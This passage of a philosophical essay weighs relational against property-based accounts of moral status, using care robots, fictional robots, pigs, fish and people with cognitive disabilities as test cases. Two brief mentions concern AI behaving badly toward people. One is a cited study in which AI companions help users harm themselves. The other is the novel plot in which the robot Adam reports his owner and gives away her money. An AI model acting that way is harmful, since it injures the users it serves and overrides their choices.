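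Müller's broader charge is relativism. He argues that if our responses determine moral status, nobody can respond wrongly, no view of moral status is better than another, and there is no moral progress. He adds that a relationalist who believes in robot rights couldn't even criticize someone who said, "Robots have no moral status *for me*."

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, develops a similar worry with the example of a robot gardener. Whenever its weeding isn't good enough, its owner treats it in ways that make it show convincing signs of distress. As a realist, Torrance thinks there are correct answers to whether the robot really feels distress and whether it is all right to treat it like that, even if we can never be sure what they are. A "social-relationist" thinks there are no correct answers beyond the attitudes a society comes to adopt.

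According to Torrance, a society could make two kinds of mistake. It might spend resources that people need on vast numbers of machines that feel nothing. Or it might cause immense suffering to machines that it wrongly believes cannot feel. He doubts that a social-relational view can make sense of either mistake. He adds that the second kind of mistake is already common among humans, since oppressors often deny that their victims can suffer.

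The difficulty of detecting suffering doesn't weaken this argument. Astrobiologists may disagree about what would prove there is life on a distant planet, but whether life exists there doesn't depend on their opinions. Torrance also suggests eleven conditions for assessing artificial agents, including a suitable neural structure, fluent social interaction with humans, and passing conversational tests for consciousness. A realist can therefore treat our relations with a machine as evidence about its moral status without thinking that they create it.

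Torrance's best example reverses the roles: intelligent machines hold a convention to celebrate the 500th anniversary of Alan Turing's birth and discuss whether human beings are conscious. Some argue that there is no fact of the matter. Torrance expects that few humans listening in would be comfortable with that position, since it is hard to think of anything more plainly factual than our own consciousness.

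Torrance seems to be right about consciousness. If I have a toothache, robots can't change that by passing a resolution. But moral status needs a further argument because, as Torrance notes, realists don't have to connect it to consciousness as he does. Realism also doesn't automatically favour intrinsic properties. Kittay says that being someone's child is enough for full moral status, and a society can be mistaken about who is someone's child, or know it and ignore it. Torrance's argument is therefore a problem for relationalists who think that moral status depends on what people believe or say, but it doesn't refute those who base moral status on relations that exist whatever people think.

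The robot convention also helps explain the complaint that relationalism is centred on human beings. Gunkel objects that, in older theories, humans write the rules for membership of the moral community and then act as "judge and jury". Barrow (2022), in *Thinking unwise*, replies that relationalists have abolished the rules, but a human being still decides, case by case, whether a relation with a robot or an animal is satisfactory, and can usually control whether there is a relation at all. Sætra makes a similar complaint.

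Both critics accept that relationalists could admit this. Sætra says that being human-centred isn't necessarily bad, and humans also have to choose the relevant property on the properties approach. But if we wrongly decide that fish can't feel pain, they still feel it, and on that approach we can say that we have wronged them. If fish get their moral status from our judgement, it is much harder to explain what we got wrong.

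### Boomer's funeral

Barrow also complains that relationalism doesn't tell us what to do. A group of soldiers became so attached to their robot, Boomer, that they awarded it two medals and held a funeral for it. Someone who had never served with Boomer might have seen it as just another machine. Barrow thinks relationalists have to say that Boomer had moral status for the soldiers and none for the outsider, but can't say whose view anyone should follow. Similarly, Barrow asks on what grounds a relationalist could condemn a stranger for mistreating Jibo, a household robot, when the family that owns it considers it almost one of them.

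Bell's argument about agent-neutral reasons helps with Jibo, because the stranger can recognize that the robot is *somebody's* companion. It helps less when relations conflict. Suppose one soldier loved Boomer and another, whose foot it had crushed, hated it. Both have a history with the robot, and if the first relation gives Boomer moral status, it isn't clear why the second doesn't count against that status. We might say that people who love a thing see what is valuable in it and people who hate it don't, but this would mean that the thing was valuable before anyone loved it.

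Barrow perhaps overstates how helpful the properties approach is, since that approach can't tell us how to treat a lobster until we know whether lobsters are sentient. But two people who disagree about the lobster are at least both disagreeing about whether it is sentient, and one of them is right.

Several of these complaints reappear in *On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026), a chapter that defends the properties approach. It raises five objections to relationalism:

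- It makes moral status depend on human recognition.
- It neglects intrinsic properties.
- It has a human-centred bias.
- It leaves out AI that isn't social.
- It is open to exploitation.

The objection about AI that isn't social resembles the case of the cat on the island. If moral status depends on relations, a conscious machine that ran a warehouse at night and never met anyone might have no claim on us.

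The objection that relationalism neglects intrinsic properties is weaker, because relationalists deny that these properties ground moral status. It also fits poorly with Sætra's view that relationalism secretly depends on them, unless the two objections apply to different relational theories.

### Companions designed to be loved

Exploitation is a more practical worry, because a company can set out to make people love its products. *Dangerous liaisons* (2025) argues that we are often mistaken in how we relate morally to others, and that social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its developers purposely give it the traits and forms of interaction that we take to matter in our relations with people and animals. The article concludes that if we can't trust these appearances, we need some further ground for deciding which relations properly involve moral status. It applies this conclusion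 to relational accounts of *human* moral status too.

People's attachment to these products can also end badly. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which proposes a relational framework, cites a study of 35,390 excerpts from conversations with AI companions that identified six categories of harmful behaviour, including helping users to harm themselves. It also cites Muldoon and Parke's term "cruel companionship" for products that promise intimacy while ruling out genuine reciprocity. These harms show that a strong attachment can be a poor guide to whether a relationship is good, but they concern the users, so they don't settle whether the companions have moral status.

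A relationalist could respond that manipulation invalidates a relation, much as threats invalidate a promise, so an attachment that a company engineered for profit doesn't count. This rule is promising because it depends on how the relation came about, not on any feature of the product. But it gives the wrong results. It would probably exclude Paro, and might even exclude some breeds of dog, but it would include Wilson because nobody designed the volleyball to be loved.

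### Moral status as a social fact

Coeckelbergh's most developed reply to the charge of relativism dates from 2023 and draws on the philosophy of language. Some utterances do things instead of describing them. For example, a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married. Coeckelbergh thinks that talk about moral status works partly like this. When people declare that all human beings have rights, they help to make those rights a social reality, which they have to keep reaffirming in what they say and do. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh explain that, on this "performative" view, moral status has a kind of stability because it becomes a social fact, like the value of banknotes, which doesn't disappear when one person decides they are just paper.

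Coeckelbergh accepts that moral status may then vary between cultures, but denies that it is up to each individual. He also considers a weaker version, in which public declarations explain how we come to treat beings as having moral status but don't settle whether they have it. This version avoids relativism, but only because it is no longer an account of what gives a being moral status. So the reply to Müller has to rest on the stronger version.

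The stronger version can distinguish the seal from the blanket. Suppose a country's laws and customs treat care robots as members of the household and blankets as bedding. The seal then has a status that the blanket lacks, and the difference consists entirely in what people have said and done. Müller's fondness for pencils doesn't give them such a status, because he can't establish a social fact by himself. But if another country honoured its blankets and discarded its seals, it would be no less correct. We couldn't tell from the seal's status in the first country which country had treated it better.

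This result may be tolerable for seals and blankets, but it is much harder to accept when a society denies moral status to some human beings. A slave society declares in its laws, sales registers and everyday speech that some people are property, and these declarations can last for centuries. Coeckelbergh observes that if somebody claimed today that certain humans had no moral status, most people would ignore the claim because it no longer makes sense to us. But in a society that took slavery for granted, abolitionists seemed to be talking nonsense.

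Gunkel and Coeckelbergh nevertheless maintain that their approach allows us to criticize exclusion and abuse without a fixed criterion. Without one, the abolitionist can still accuse her country of breaking its word if it has declared that all men are equal. That can be a powerful argument, but it fails against a country that has made no such declaration. She can also point out, as Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do, that privileged groups have usually dictated who counts. But the slaveholders also dictated the status of their chairs, and nobody thinks the chairs were treated unjustly. If she says that the slaves should have had a voice in the decision, she is relying on the fact that they, unlike the chairs, had views to express.

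Another reply is that relationalism is a form of ethical pluralism, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, following Charles Ess, place between relativism and absolutism. Pluralists believe that different cultures can interpret the same norms in different ways. For example, two peoples may both honour their dead, one by burying them and the other by burning them. Barrow, drawing on the philosopher Kęstutis Mosakas, objects that pluralists normally accept several basic values, whereas Gunkel rejects any criterion set in advance. Barrow thinks Gunkel is back with relativism unless he adds a principle for ranking different judgements about moral status, but that principle would be the kind of central criterion Gunkel criticizes.

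In the slave society, a slaveholder can say that he too believes in respecting persons, but interprets "person" more narrowly. A pluralist who replies that he is violating the norm, not interpreting it, has to say whom the norm covers. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also cite Rosi Braidotti's "perspectivism", which respects the viewpoints of differently embodied subjects. Perspectivism condemns slavery and makes no demands on behalf of blankets, but it does both by relying on a fact about what slaves and blankets are like, namely that slaves have a point of view and blankets don't.

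A relationalist who agrees with Kittay has a better answer. The people the society enslaved were somebody's children, and many were parents whose families the auctioneers broke up. These ties existed regardless of the law, so the society was wrong to ignore them, and she can say this without mentioning any intrinsic property. But she still has to explain why the tie between a mother and her child counts when the tie between two seals from the same batch doesn't. A natural answer is that the mother and child can matter to each other. She may call this capacity an enabling condition and still insist that the tie itself grounds their moral status. But she has then used what mothers and children are like to decide which ties count.

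## Grounding moral status in the capacity to relate

Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, grounds moral status in this capacity to matter to each other. On his view, modal relationalism, a being has moral status if it *could* take part in the right kind of relationship.

Metz turned to possible relationships because theories based on actual ones leave out too many beings. *An African Theory of Moral Status* (Metz 2011) begins with Noddings's original ethic of care, on which I have direct duties only to those who respond to my care, or would. That excludes a patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease who no longer responds to anyone. Basing moral status on community membership instead would exclude hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement. If a prisoner's status came from his ties to other people, the guards could stop his visits and so remove the reason not to mistreat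 him.

Possible relationships can also account for the moral status of the cat trapped on the far side of the castaway's island. Nobody has ever met the cat, but anyone who did could feel sorry for it and free its leg.

### Identity, solidarity and the word "capable"

Metz draws on a strand of sub-Saharan African thought that he sums up in the saying "A person is a person through other persons". Writers in this tradition put communal relationships at the centre of morality, and Metz divides these relationships into two parts. To *identify* with others is to think of yourself and them as a "we" and to pursue shared projects. To show *solidarity* with them is to help them for their own sake, and to feel glad when they flourish and bad when they don't. A communal relationship needs both. Colleagues can think of themselves as a "we" without caring how the others fare, and a philanthropist can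 care about people she doesn't regard as part of her group. Together, identity and solidarity are roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

A being is the *subject* of such a relationship if it identifies with others and shows solidarity with them. It is the *object* if others relate to it in this way. When a woman nurses an injured pigeon, she is the subject and the pigeon is the object, even if it never responds to her. A being that can be both subject and object has full moral status, one that can only be an object has partial moral status, and one that can be neither has none. So most human beings have full status, most animals have partial status, and rocks have none. Chimpanzees and gorillas may be able to act as subjects to some extent, which would give them a higher moral status than other animals.

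Partial status comes in degrees, though only large differences count. If dogs were slightly easier to befriend than cats, the two would still have the same status. When urgent interests conflict, those of the being with higher status come first, but its trivial interests don't outweigh a lower-status being's urgent ones. We may therefore shoot a pig if a person would otherwise starve, but not just to enjoy the taste of its meat.

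Metz considers a being capable of a communal relationship if it could take part without a change in its nature. People who are asleep, drunk or ill, or who choose not to sympathize with anyone, can still be subjects of such a relationship. Similarly, an animal can still be an object of one if nobody knows it exists, or if people fear it, find it disgusting or believe falsehoods about it. These obstacles are contingent. For example, a rat that disgusts everyone around it could still be somebody's pet. A rock couldn't be an object of solidarity however we felt about it, because nothing can go well or badly for it.

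Unlike Coeckelbergh's theory, Metz's can therefore answer the slave society case. The slaveholders' refusal to think of the slaves as part of a "we" is only a contingent obstacle to communal relationships. The slaves could be both subjects and objects of such relationships, so they have full moral status whatever their legal status.

### The castaway's capacity

The objection to this is that a capacity fixed by a thing's nature looks like an intrinsic property described by its effects. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never touches water. We need to mention water to say what solubility is, but the lump is soluble because of how its molecules hold together, so a perfect duplicate would be soluble too. The castaway's capacity for friendship seems similar. We need to mention other people to describe it, but he has it because of what he is like, and a perfect duplicate of him on another island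 would have it too.

Metz defines an intrinsic property as one that includes no essential connection to any other being, and he could say that a capacity for friendship does include such a connection. But if a property is relational whenever its description mentions others, a great many properties are relational. Metz suggests in a footnote that Kant's view might count as relational, because it rests on a capacity to act on principles that everyone could follow, or to respect rational nature wherever it is found. Since Kant is a standard example of the properties approach, a definition that might make his view relational won't help us tell the two approaches apart.

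It is also unclear why the capacity to be a subject should raise a being's status. In *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, Woodard imagines two beings, Agent and Patient. Agent is by nature able to act, but accidents prevent her from ever doing so. Patient has no capacity to act at all. We can give the same benefit to either, but not to both. Metz's theory implies that we should choose Agent, and Woodard can't see why Agent's interests should matter more.

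Metz says that the capacity for friendship itself has the highest value, because he wants a theory on which we respect individuals rather than produce as much friendship as possible. Woodard finds it more natural to think that the capacity is valuable because friendship is. That view would give relationships a real role in explaining moral status. But if Metz adopted it, he would have to explain how a prisoner who will never see anyone again gets his status from friendships that won't happen.

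So the objection seems right about full moral status. On Metz's theory, the castaway differs from the cat because he can think of himself as part of a "we" and act for the sake of others. This capacity for friendship could serve as *p* in Coeckelbergh's three-line argument. It would be an unusual choice, and perhaps a better one than autonomy, but the argument would have the same form.

### Rocks, knives and fish

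The capacity to be an *object* is more like a key's power to open a particular door than like solubility. If somebody changes the lock, the key loses this power without itself changing. Similarly, whether we can befriend dogs depends on human nature as well as on dogs. If humans had evolved without the ability to sympathize with other species, dogs could be exactly as they are and still lack the capacity to be objects of our friendship. This is Metz's main defence, and it shows that the capacity is not strictly intrinsic.

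But human nature is the same whichever thing we are considering, so it can't explain why dogs have moral status and rocks don't. Metz excludes rocks because things can't go better or worse for them. Knives are harder for him to exclude, because a knife can be a better or worse example of its kind, and somebody might keep one sharp for the knife's own sake. Metz accepts that solidarity can include helping a thing to be a good example of its kind, but only if the thing also has a welfare. This requirement also excludes trees, and Metz says it is the easiest way to exclude knives.

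Welfare therefore seems to ground moral status in Metz's account. In a chapter for Tosam and Masitera's collection *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), he says that, roughly, a being has moral status if it has "intentional states and a quality of life" and we are in a position to affect it. (Intentional states are mental states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires.) The first two conditions describe the being itself. Only the last is about us, and it looks like an enabling condition. I must be able to reach someone to have a duty to help her, but that isn't why she matters.

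Metz gives this last condition more weight than that. He considers intelligent, sentient beings in another galaxy whom we could never affect, and concludes that they have no moral status in relation to us, though they might still have great value and even a dignity. This conclusion is properly relational, since exact duplicates of these beings living next door would have moral status. But it fits badly with what he says about the hermit, whose isolation is only a contingent obstacle. Bringing the aliens here wouldn't change their nature, just as moving to town wouldn't change the hermit's.

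Metz could reply that welfare is only an enabling condition, and that a being's moral status comes from our ability to befriend it. To test this, we need a case in which one is present without the other.

Fish may provide a case in which Metz's theory and a theory based on sentience give different answers. Metz ranks fish below most warm-blooded animals, either because they are less sentient or because of "the dispositions of human nature". Suppose biologists established that carp suffer as much as dogs do, but that human beings are by nature much less able to sympathize with carp. Carp would then have a lower status than dogs on Metz's theory, but not on one based on sentience. Metz's answer seems wrong here, because our lack of sympathy doesn't make a carp's pain any milder. In 2011 he said he had no space to address a similar question, whether his theory gives cuter animals a higher status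 than ugly ones. He could treat our lack of sympathy for carp as a contingent obstacle, like disgust. But if he discounts every human reaction that seems unfair to an animal, the animal's welfare will determine its status after all.

Coates argued in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status* (2025) that the theory doesn't entail a sentience requirement. Coates thinks Metz added the rule about welfare only to exclude knives, and doesn't need it. A collector may care about her knives for their own sake, but she doesn't think of herself and them as a "we", so identity already excludes them. But people do identify with living things that feel nothing. Coates cites African environmental thinkers who describe human beings as living in community with the whole of nature, and the philosopher Paul Taylor's account of naturalists who study a single organism for so long that they begin to see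 the world from its point of view. On this version of the theory, plants have moral status, as do soils and rivers that help sustain life, though less than sentient animals.

This would free the theory from its dependence on welfare, and being part of the web of life is plainly a relational property. But the revised theory has trouble excluding artefacts. Coates is probably right that typical human beings can't identify with a knife, but the soldiers who gave Boomer two medals and a funeral seem to have thought of it as one of them, and they were presumably typical. If the theory no longer requires welfare, it is hard to see how it excludes Boomer or the companion seal. Someone who wants to exclude them could follow another of Coates's suggestions and rebuild the theory around friendship in the ordinary sense. That kind of friendship arguably requires a friend whose life can go well or badly,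 though, so the objection about welfare would apply again.

### Alike inside, different in status

Metz's other evidence that his theory is relational is a comparison between animals and human beings who have severe cognitive disabilities. He thinks some of these people can't be subjects of a communal relationship, and some animals have the same mental abilities as they do. But typical human beings are much more able to include such a person in a "we", sympathize with her and help her than to do the same with an animal. So on his theory she has a higher partial status than the animal, though the two have the same internal properties. This is also his reply to the argument from marginal cases.

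Metz holds that we are more *able* to befriend these people than to befriend animals, partly because we do much more for them. A 2023 critique in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* objects that what we do is different from what we can do. It also cites research on cooperation between people and wild animals. Honeyguide birds and dolphins find food, people use tools to make it available to themselves and the animals, and each side adjusts its behaviour to the other's signals. There are reports of similar cooperation with wolves and orcas. If such animals can cooperate with us and some human beings can't, the theory may rank the animals above those human beings, the opposite of what Metz intended.

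Metz (2025), in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, answers that cooperation in his sense is more demanding. A subject has to be aware of another's mind as distinct from its own, and hold back its own inclinations in order to further what it takes to be the other's ends. He doubts that the studies of wolves and orcas show this, though he thinks chimpanzees might qualify. The reply is reasonable, since a honeyguide may lead people to food only because this gets it a meal, without any idea of what they want. But Metz is then defining a subject by the ability to understand other minds, which is the kind of mental capacity that defenders of the properties approach have always cited.

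Metz also maintains that what we often do is some evidence of what we can readily do. That evidence is weak, because what we do also depends on law and custom. In the twentieth century many countries shut people with cognitive disabilities away in large institutions, where few outsiders ever met them. Their isolation was a contingent obstacle by Metz's own standards, so it didn't show that they were hard to befriend.

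His remaining evidence is that the biological, psychological and social nature of these human beings is more like ours than any animal's. This may well be true, but then the woman and the animal don't have the same internal properties. They have similar mental abilities but differ in many other ways, some of which make it easier for us to befriend her.

Critics have called this favouritism towards our own species, and Metz (2017) already replied to Kai Horsthemke's version of the charge in *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*. In the chapter for Tosam and Masitera, he answers that a non-human being with a nature like ours, whom we could befriend just as well, would have the same status. This is a good reply to the charge of speciesism, but it is less helpful against the charge that his theory relies on intrinsic properties, because it commits him to the view that beings with the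 same nature have the same status.

Metz's comparison of foetuses with newborn babies comes closer to what he needs. Late in pregnancy, a foetus may be biologically identical to a baby born early. Metz thinks the baby has a higher status because it cries, looks people in the eye and is out in the world where they can respond to it, so the difference lies partly in where the two are. But being inside the womb looks like another contingent obstacle. To deny this, Metz has to say that foetuses are hidden from us "by their nature", yet delivery changes a foetus's location more than its nature.

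### One Paro or every Paro

Sætra's point about Paro is a problem for anyone who moves from actual to possible relationships. Suppose a care home manager wants a rule about which robot seals the staff may throw away. She could protect only the seal that has spent five years with a resident. But if only actual relationships count, a hermit has no claim on us either. She could instead protect every Paro because people *can* bond with Paros. To explain why the rule doesn't also cover a toaster, she would then have to cite features of the Paros themselves, such as their fur and the way they turn their heads.

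She could say, as Metz does, that the capacity for a bond depends on people as well as on the seal. But the people are the same for the seal and the toaster, so the difference must come from the machines. Metz would protect neither seal for its own sake, because neither has a welfare.

Metz combines the two options for human beings. On his view, everyone who can relate to others has moral status, and those who actually share a relationship have some extra reason to meet each other's needs first. This works well for the prisoner, who keeps his status when his friends stop visiting and loses only the extra attention that friends owe him. It doesn't help the companion seal, because the extra reasons hold only for those in the relationship, and they are reasons to favour beings that already have moral status, which the seal doesn't yet have.

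### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, also draw on African relational thought, but they combine actual and possible relationships differently. For them, a being's status depends on both its capacity to relate and how far it *exercises* that capacity. They call a being with high moral standing a "person", and they apply their view to robots by comparing two from recent novels.

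For Jecker and colleagues, a person needs to live in community with others and to have virtues such as kindness and loyalty, but doesn't need to be sentient. They conclude that Klara, in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, is a person and that Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, is not. Klara is an "artificial friend" to a sick girl. She is loyal and kind, and becomes part of the household. Adam is sentient, brilliant and morally strict. He reports one of his owners for lying in court to convict the man who raped her friend, and he gives away the money she shares with her partner. Her partner then destroys him with a hammer.

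They are interested in how a robot behaves within its relationships, not in what it feels, so kindness is not another intrinsic property in their theory, though it may look like one. A duplicate of Klara that had never left its box would have the same circuits but no friends, and so a lower standing. Unlike Metz's theory, theirs can therefore treat the two Klaras differently, and perhaps the two seals as well. But the original difficulty then returns. A prisoner in solitary confinement has little chance to exercise his capacity to relate, so he would seem to have a lower status than the guard who goes home to his family every evening.

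They also imagine Klara-Q+, a future robot that relates to people better than any human being could. Other things being equal, they would save a human being over her because, they say, we judge from a human standpoint. But if moral status depended on how well a being relates to people, Klara-Q+ should come first. Being human seems to matter in itself here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would also call being human a relational property, but it isn't the relationship that was supposed to make Klara a person.

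Their conclusion about Adam leaves open whether he has some lesser moral status, since they allow that beings who aren't persons can still matter for their own sake. In the novel, a fictional Alan Turing tells Charlie he hopes that what Charlie did to Adam with a hammer will one day be a serious crime. Turing's reason is that Adam was sentient and had a self. He doesn't mention whether Adam had been a good friend to anyone, and if Adam could suffer, it is hard to see why not having been one would make the hammer blow less wrong.

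## Relational views of animals and the role of sentience

Animals are a better test of relational theories than robots, because hardly anyone doubts that pigs and dogs can suffer, while readers have to take McEwan's word for it that Adam can. Once we agree about what an animal can feel, we can ask what its relations with people add to its moral status.

### The pig and the dog

In *Facing Animals*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2014) begin by observing that most writers on animals' moral status think it should depend on intrinsic properties, such as whether an animal can feel pain. Yet we kill and eat pigs, which are very similar to us and feel pain, while we treat dogs as friends or even children. One response is to demand consistency and tell people to stop eating pigs. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would rather postpone judgement until they understand how people come to include some animals and leave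 out others. So they ask, "What are the conditions under which an entity becomes a moral subject?" instead of asking what properties an animal has. In Levinas's terms, they want to know what it takes for an animal to show us a face. They avoid asking whether an animal *has* a face, because that would make the face one more property to look for.

They describe several such conditions. One is whether the animal has a name, and farming families often forbid their children to name the animals they intend to slaughter. Another is vocabulary, since English speakers raise pigs but eat pork. Where an animal lives also affects whether it is a "who", like a dog in the house, or a "what", like a pig in an industrial shed. People who work in the shed have little chance to get to know the pig.

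Pigs differ from dogs in many ways, so it helps to compare two sister pigs from the same litter. The farmer's daughter takes one into the house, names her Doris and lets her sleep by the stove. The other goes to the fattening shed with a number on her ear tag. The sisters can feel and understand the same things, but the family wouldn't eat Doris, just as they wouldn't eat the dog.

A relationalist may say that Doris has a moral status her sister lacks, and that it must come from her life with the family, since the sisters have the same capacities. A defender of the properties approach will say that the sisters have the same status, which the family respects in Doris's case and violates in her sister's. The family's behaviour can't settle the matter, because both sides describe it in the same way. Experiments on how people judge the minds of the animals they eat may show how the family can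 treat the sisters so differently, but not whether Doris's sister is wronged.

The first reading was easier to accept for the two robot seals, because the seal in the cupboard doesn't mind what happens to it. But if a farmhand kicks Doris's sister for fun, she squeals and limps just as Doris would. It seems absurd to say that her lack of a name means he hasn't wronged her.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't say this. They say their analysis takes no straightforward moral position and doesn't imply that we should treat farm animals more personally. But they also describe industrial farming as "defacing" animals and preventing their faces from appearing, which suggests that the shed conceals something about the sister that was there before anyone met her, most obviously her capacity to suffer. They might answer that the shed only prevents a relation that would otherwise have formed. In that case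 her claim on us would come from a possible relation, and they would have to explain, as Metz tries to, why such a relation is possible with a pig and not with a turnip.

Their dolphin example has a similar difficulty. The Indian government declared dolphins to be "non-human persons" with rights to life and liberty. One could defend the declaration by citing biologists' evidence that dolphins are intelligent and call each other by something like names. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel point instead to the history through which people came to know dolphins, and add that the declaration itself changes the dolphins' moral standing. It may well change their legal standing. But suppose a fisherman harpoons a dolphin that has just swum out of Indian waters. He hurts it as much as he would have inside them, and it is hard to believe that he wrongs it any less.

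A critic writing on Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) calls the change of question at best an interesting diversion, because people ask about moral status to avoid mistreating anyone. He worries that it could even excuse neglect by letting us keep thinking that the cows in the fields don't matter because we haven't named them or invited them in. Singer's question about suffering is much more disruptive. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can fairly reply that exposing how people exclude animals may support a larger moral argument, and they later described this as the approach's critical role. But the larger argument still needs a premise about why the sister deserves better.

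### Palmer on duties to help

The philosopher Clare Palmer supplies that premise openly in *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010). She starts from the widely shared view that we shouldn't make animals suffer gratuitously, because they feel pain. She then argues that relations and history affect whether we should also help them. In her view, we have no responsibility to assist animals that live independently in the wild. But we may have one if humans have bred animals to be dependent or destroyed their habitat, much as parents have special obligations to their children and some groups owe reparations to others.

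So a wild boar starving in a hard winter has a claim on us not to torment it, but normally no claim to be fed. The farmer owes food and shelter to both piglets, because he bred them to depend on him. On this view, even without affection, his relation to the sister in the shed is very close, because he controls everything she eats and everywhere she can go.

The lecture notes *Palmer, Ch 3* list several good reasons for Palmer not to rely on affection. People deliberately avoid getting to know the animals they eat or experiment on, so if duties depended on affection, people could escape them this way. We would also have to decide which emotions to trust, since racists have attachments too. And it would be strange if an obligation to an animal depended on what the obligated person was like, and not on anything about the animal.

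Philosophers who emphasize capacities can accept much of this. Robin Attfield, whose account of duties to animals Palmer had criticized, agrees in *Reply to Clare Palmer* that special relations create duties beyond those we owe all animals because of their capacities and vulnerabilities. He bases these extra duties on the benefits of practices such as rearing animals, whereas Palmer treats past commitments and causal responsibility as mattering in their own right. Both openly acknowledge the role of sentience, so the residual-properties objection does not reveal a hidden reliance on it. A stricter relationalist might complain that Palmer has given up the main point, because on her view relations determine only what we owe to beings that already matter.

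### Whether the animal must respond

Relations matter more in Noddings's original ethic of care, which holds that we have direct duties only to those who respond to the carer, or would. The response can be as simple as that of a baby who stops crying when someone picks her up, or of Doris when she leans into the hand that scratches her back. The question is whether this requirement brings an intrinsic property back into the theory.

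If only actual responses count, the ability to respond does not itself ground moral status. Doris the pig has responded to the girl hundreds of times, while Doris's sister, who is just as able to respond, has never had the chance. The ability would then be an enabling condition, like Rosa's ability to understand a promise. Unfortunately, the sister would also have no direct claim on anyone. If it is enough that she would respond given the chance, she does have a claim, but she has it because of what pigs are like. Her ability can't merely enable a relation that grounds her status, because she has no such relation.

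The standard also has the same problem that responsiveness had with robots. If outward behaviour is enough, Paro meets the standard, and if a response must include feeling better because of the care, the standard requires sentience.

Dropping the requirement altogether would be difficult. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, imagines having a pet snail called Cecil, whom he loves and thinks of as his best friend. He says he still couldn't have a genuinely important relation with Cecil, who is too insubstantial psychologically to be a partner in one. Some one-sided relations, such as unrequited love, do matter, but only if the beloved is a suitable object of the lover's feelings. It would be irrational to make great sacrifices for Cecil.

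### The argument from marginal cases

McMahan took the term "moral individualism" from the philosopher James Rachels. Combined with a fact about how much human beings vary, the view leads to the argument from marginal cases, which in full runs roughly like this:

1. How we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to.
2. Some human beings have mental capacities no greater than those of some animals.
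3. So, other things being equal, if it is wrong to treat those human beings in a certain way, it is wrong to treat those animals in that way too.

The argument can also start from what we may do to the animals and conclude that we may do the same to the human beings. Most of its defenders want to improve the treatment of animals, but Rachels accepted some of the less welcome implications. He thought it a mistake to treat the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, who will never develop a life story of his own, with more respect than the life of a chimpanzee.

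McMahan's version is milder because he accepts that some relations, such as parenthood, create agent-relative reasons. But he holds that our basic reasons not to kill or harm anyone come from intrinsic properties.

Kittay disputes the second premise. She doubts that we can say with any certainty that a particular human has the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan replies that our minds depend on our brains, and that some infants are born without the brain structures needed for consciousness. It would be surprising if no human brain developed to a level between these infants' and a typical adult's.

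Other philosophers reject the first premise and appeal to what is normal for a species. Carl Cohen, for example, says that people whose disabilities prevent them from acting as moral agents still belong to the moral community, because what matters is the kind of being they are. McMahan answers by imagining that original sin makes every human being deserve hell from birth, except for one woman whom God happened to create without sin. She belongs to a sinful kind, but a just God would surely judge her by what she is actually like.

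### Fellow creatures

In *Eating Meat and Eating People*, Diamond (1978) objects to Singer's and Regan's whole way of arguing. She writes as a vegetarian, and thinks they have missed what is wrong with eating people. We don't eat our dead, even if they died in car accidents and their flesh would be first class. This can't be because we respect their capacity to suffer, which they no longer have. By contrast, a vegetarian concerned only with killing and suffering should have no objection to eating a cow killed by lightning.

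Diamond thinks that naming people, holding funerals for them and refusing to eat them are part of how we understand what a human being is, and don't follow from some prior fact about human capacities. Similarly, she says that we name pets, let them into the house and talk to them, but not because they have capacities that entitle them to this treatment. In her view, people who ate their pets would not have pets in the same sense of the word.

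She extends this to other animals through the idea of a fellow creature, a being that, like us, has a life to lead and lose, and whose company we might seek. This is not a biological category. It allows some farming, such as that of a friend of hers who raises pigs, gives them quite a good life, and then shoots and butchers them with a neighbour's help. But it rules out treating a pig as a mere stage in the production of meat. So Diamond can criticize the shed by asking the family to notice how badly it fits with the way they already respond to Doris. She admits that this wouldn't persuade someone who had no such responses, but she thinks abstract arguments about equality wouldn't persuade him either.

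McMahan asks what a human being with very severe cognitive impairments has that his dog lacks, apart from human biology. Kittay suggests that the answer is a shared human life when she writes of shared activities, hopes and fears, but by that standard some dogs seem to qualify better than some people. George Pitcher's memoir describes two dogs, Lupa and Remus, whom he and his partner loved as surrogate children. The dogs entered more deeply into the couple's lives than an infant who could never respond to anyone would have. McMahan concludes that people who speak of fellow creatures are either referring indirectly to intrinsic properties or describing a status that our imagination and caring have created.

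Kittay's other view, that being someone's child is enough, avoids the comparison with Lupa and Remus, because an infant is someone's child even if she never responds to anyone. But Doris and her sister are also someone's children. Kittay could say that the parent has to be a person, but then which parents count would depend on a property that sows lack. If she says instead that the parent has to be human, McMahan will ask why biology matters. She could also accept that piglets qualify, but then this relation wouldn't explain why children have a higher status than pigs.

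Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, uses the argument from marginal cases against moral individualism. She takes the argument to imply that people with advanced Alzheimer's disease deserve less consideration because of their condition. But someone who takes advantage of such a patient does something particularly vile, so she concludes that individualism is false. An individualist could reply that the patient can still be frightened and can't defend himself, and that both are facts about him. This reply is less convincing in a case Crary takes from Diamond, in which a child mocks a man with a severe intellectual disability who doesn't understand that he is being mocked, and her parents are especially outraged. The individualist could say that the parents fear for their daughter's character, which resembles Kant's reason for being kind to dogs, but they presumably think that she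 has wronged the man.

Crary's deeper argument is about how we recognize minds. Children learn what pain is partly by having others respond to their cries and by learning to respond to others' cries. So anyone who hears the sister's squeal as an expression of pain already hears it as calling for a response. If Crary is right, we don't first establish that a pig has a morally neutral capacity and then decide whether it matters. Similarly, seeing a severely impaired person as a less fortunate fellow may reveal what is missing from his life, which comparing his test scores with a dog's would not.

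This is a serious challenge to the view that properties are neutral facts, but it doesn't show that relations ground moral status. How we learn to recognize pain could depend on our responses even if pain's importance does not. Crary doesn't claim otherwise, and she defends the view that animals matter in themselves. She and Singer may disagree less about the sister in the shed than their theories suggest.

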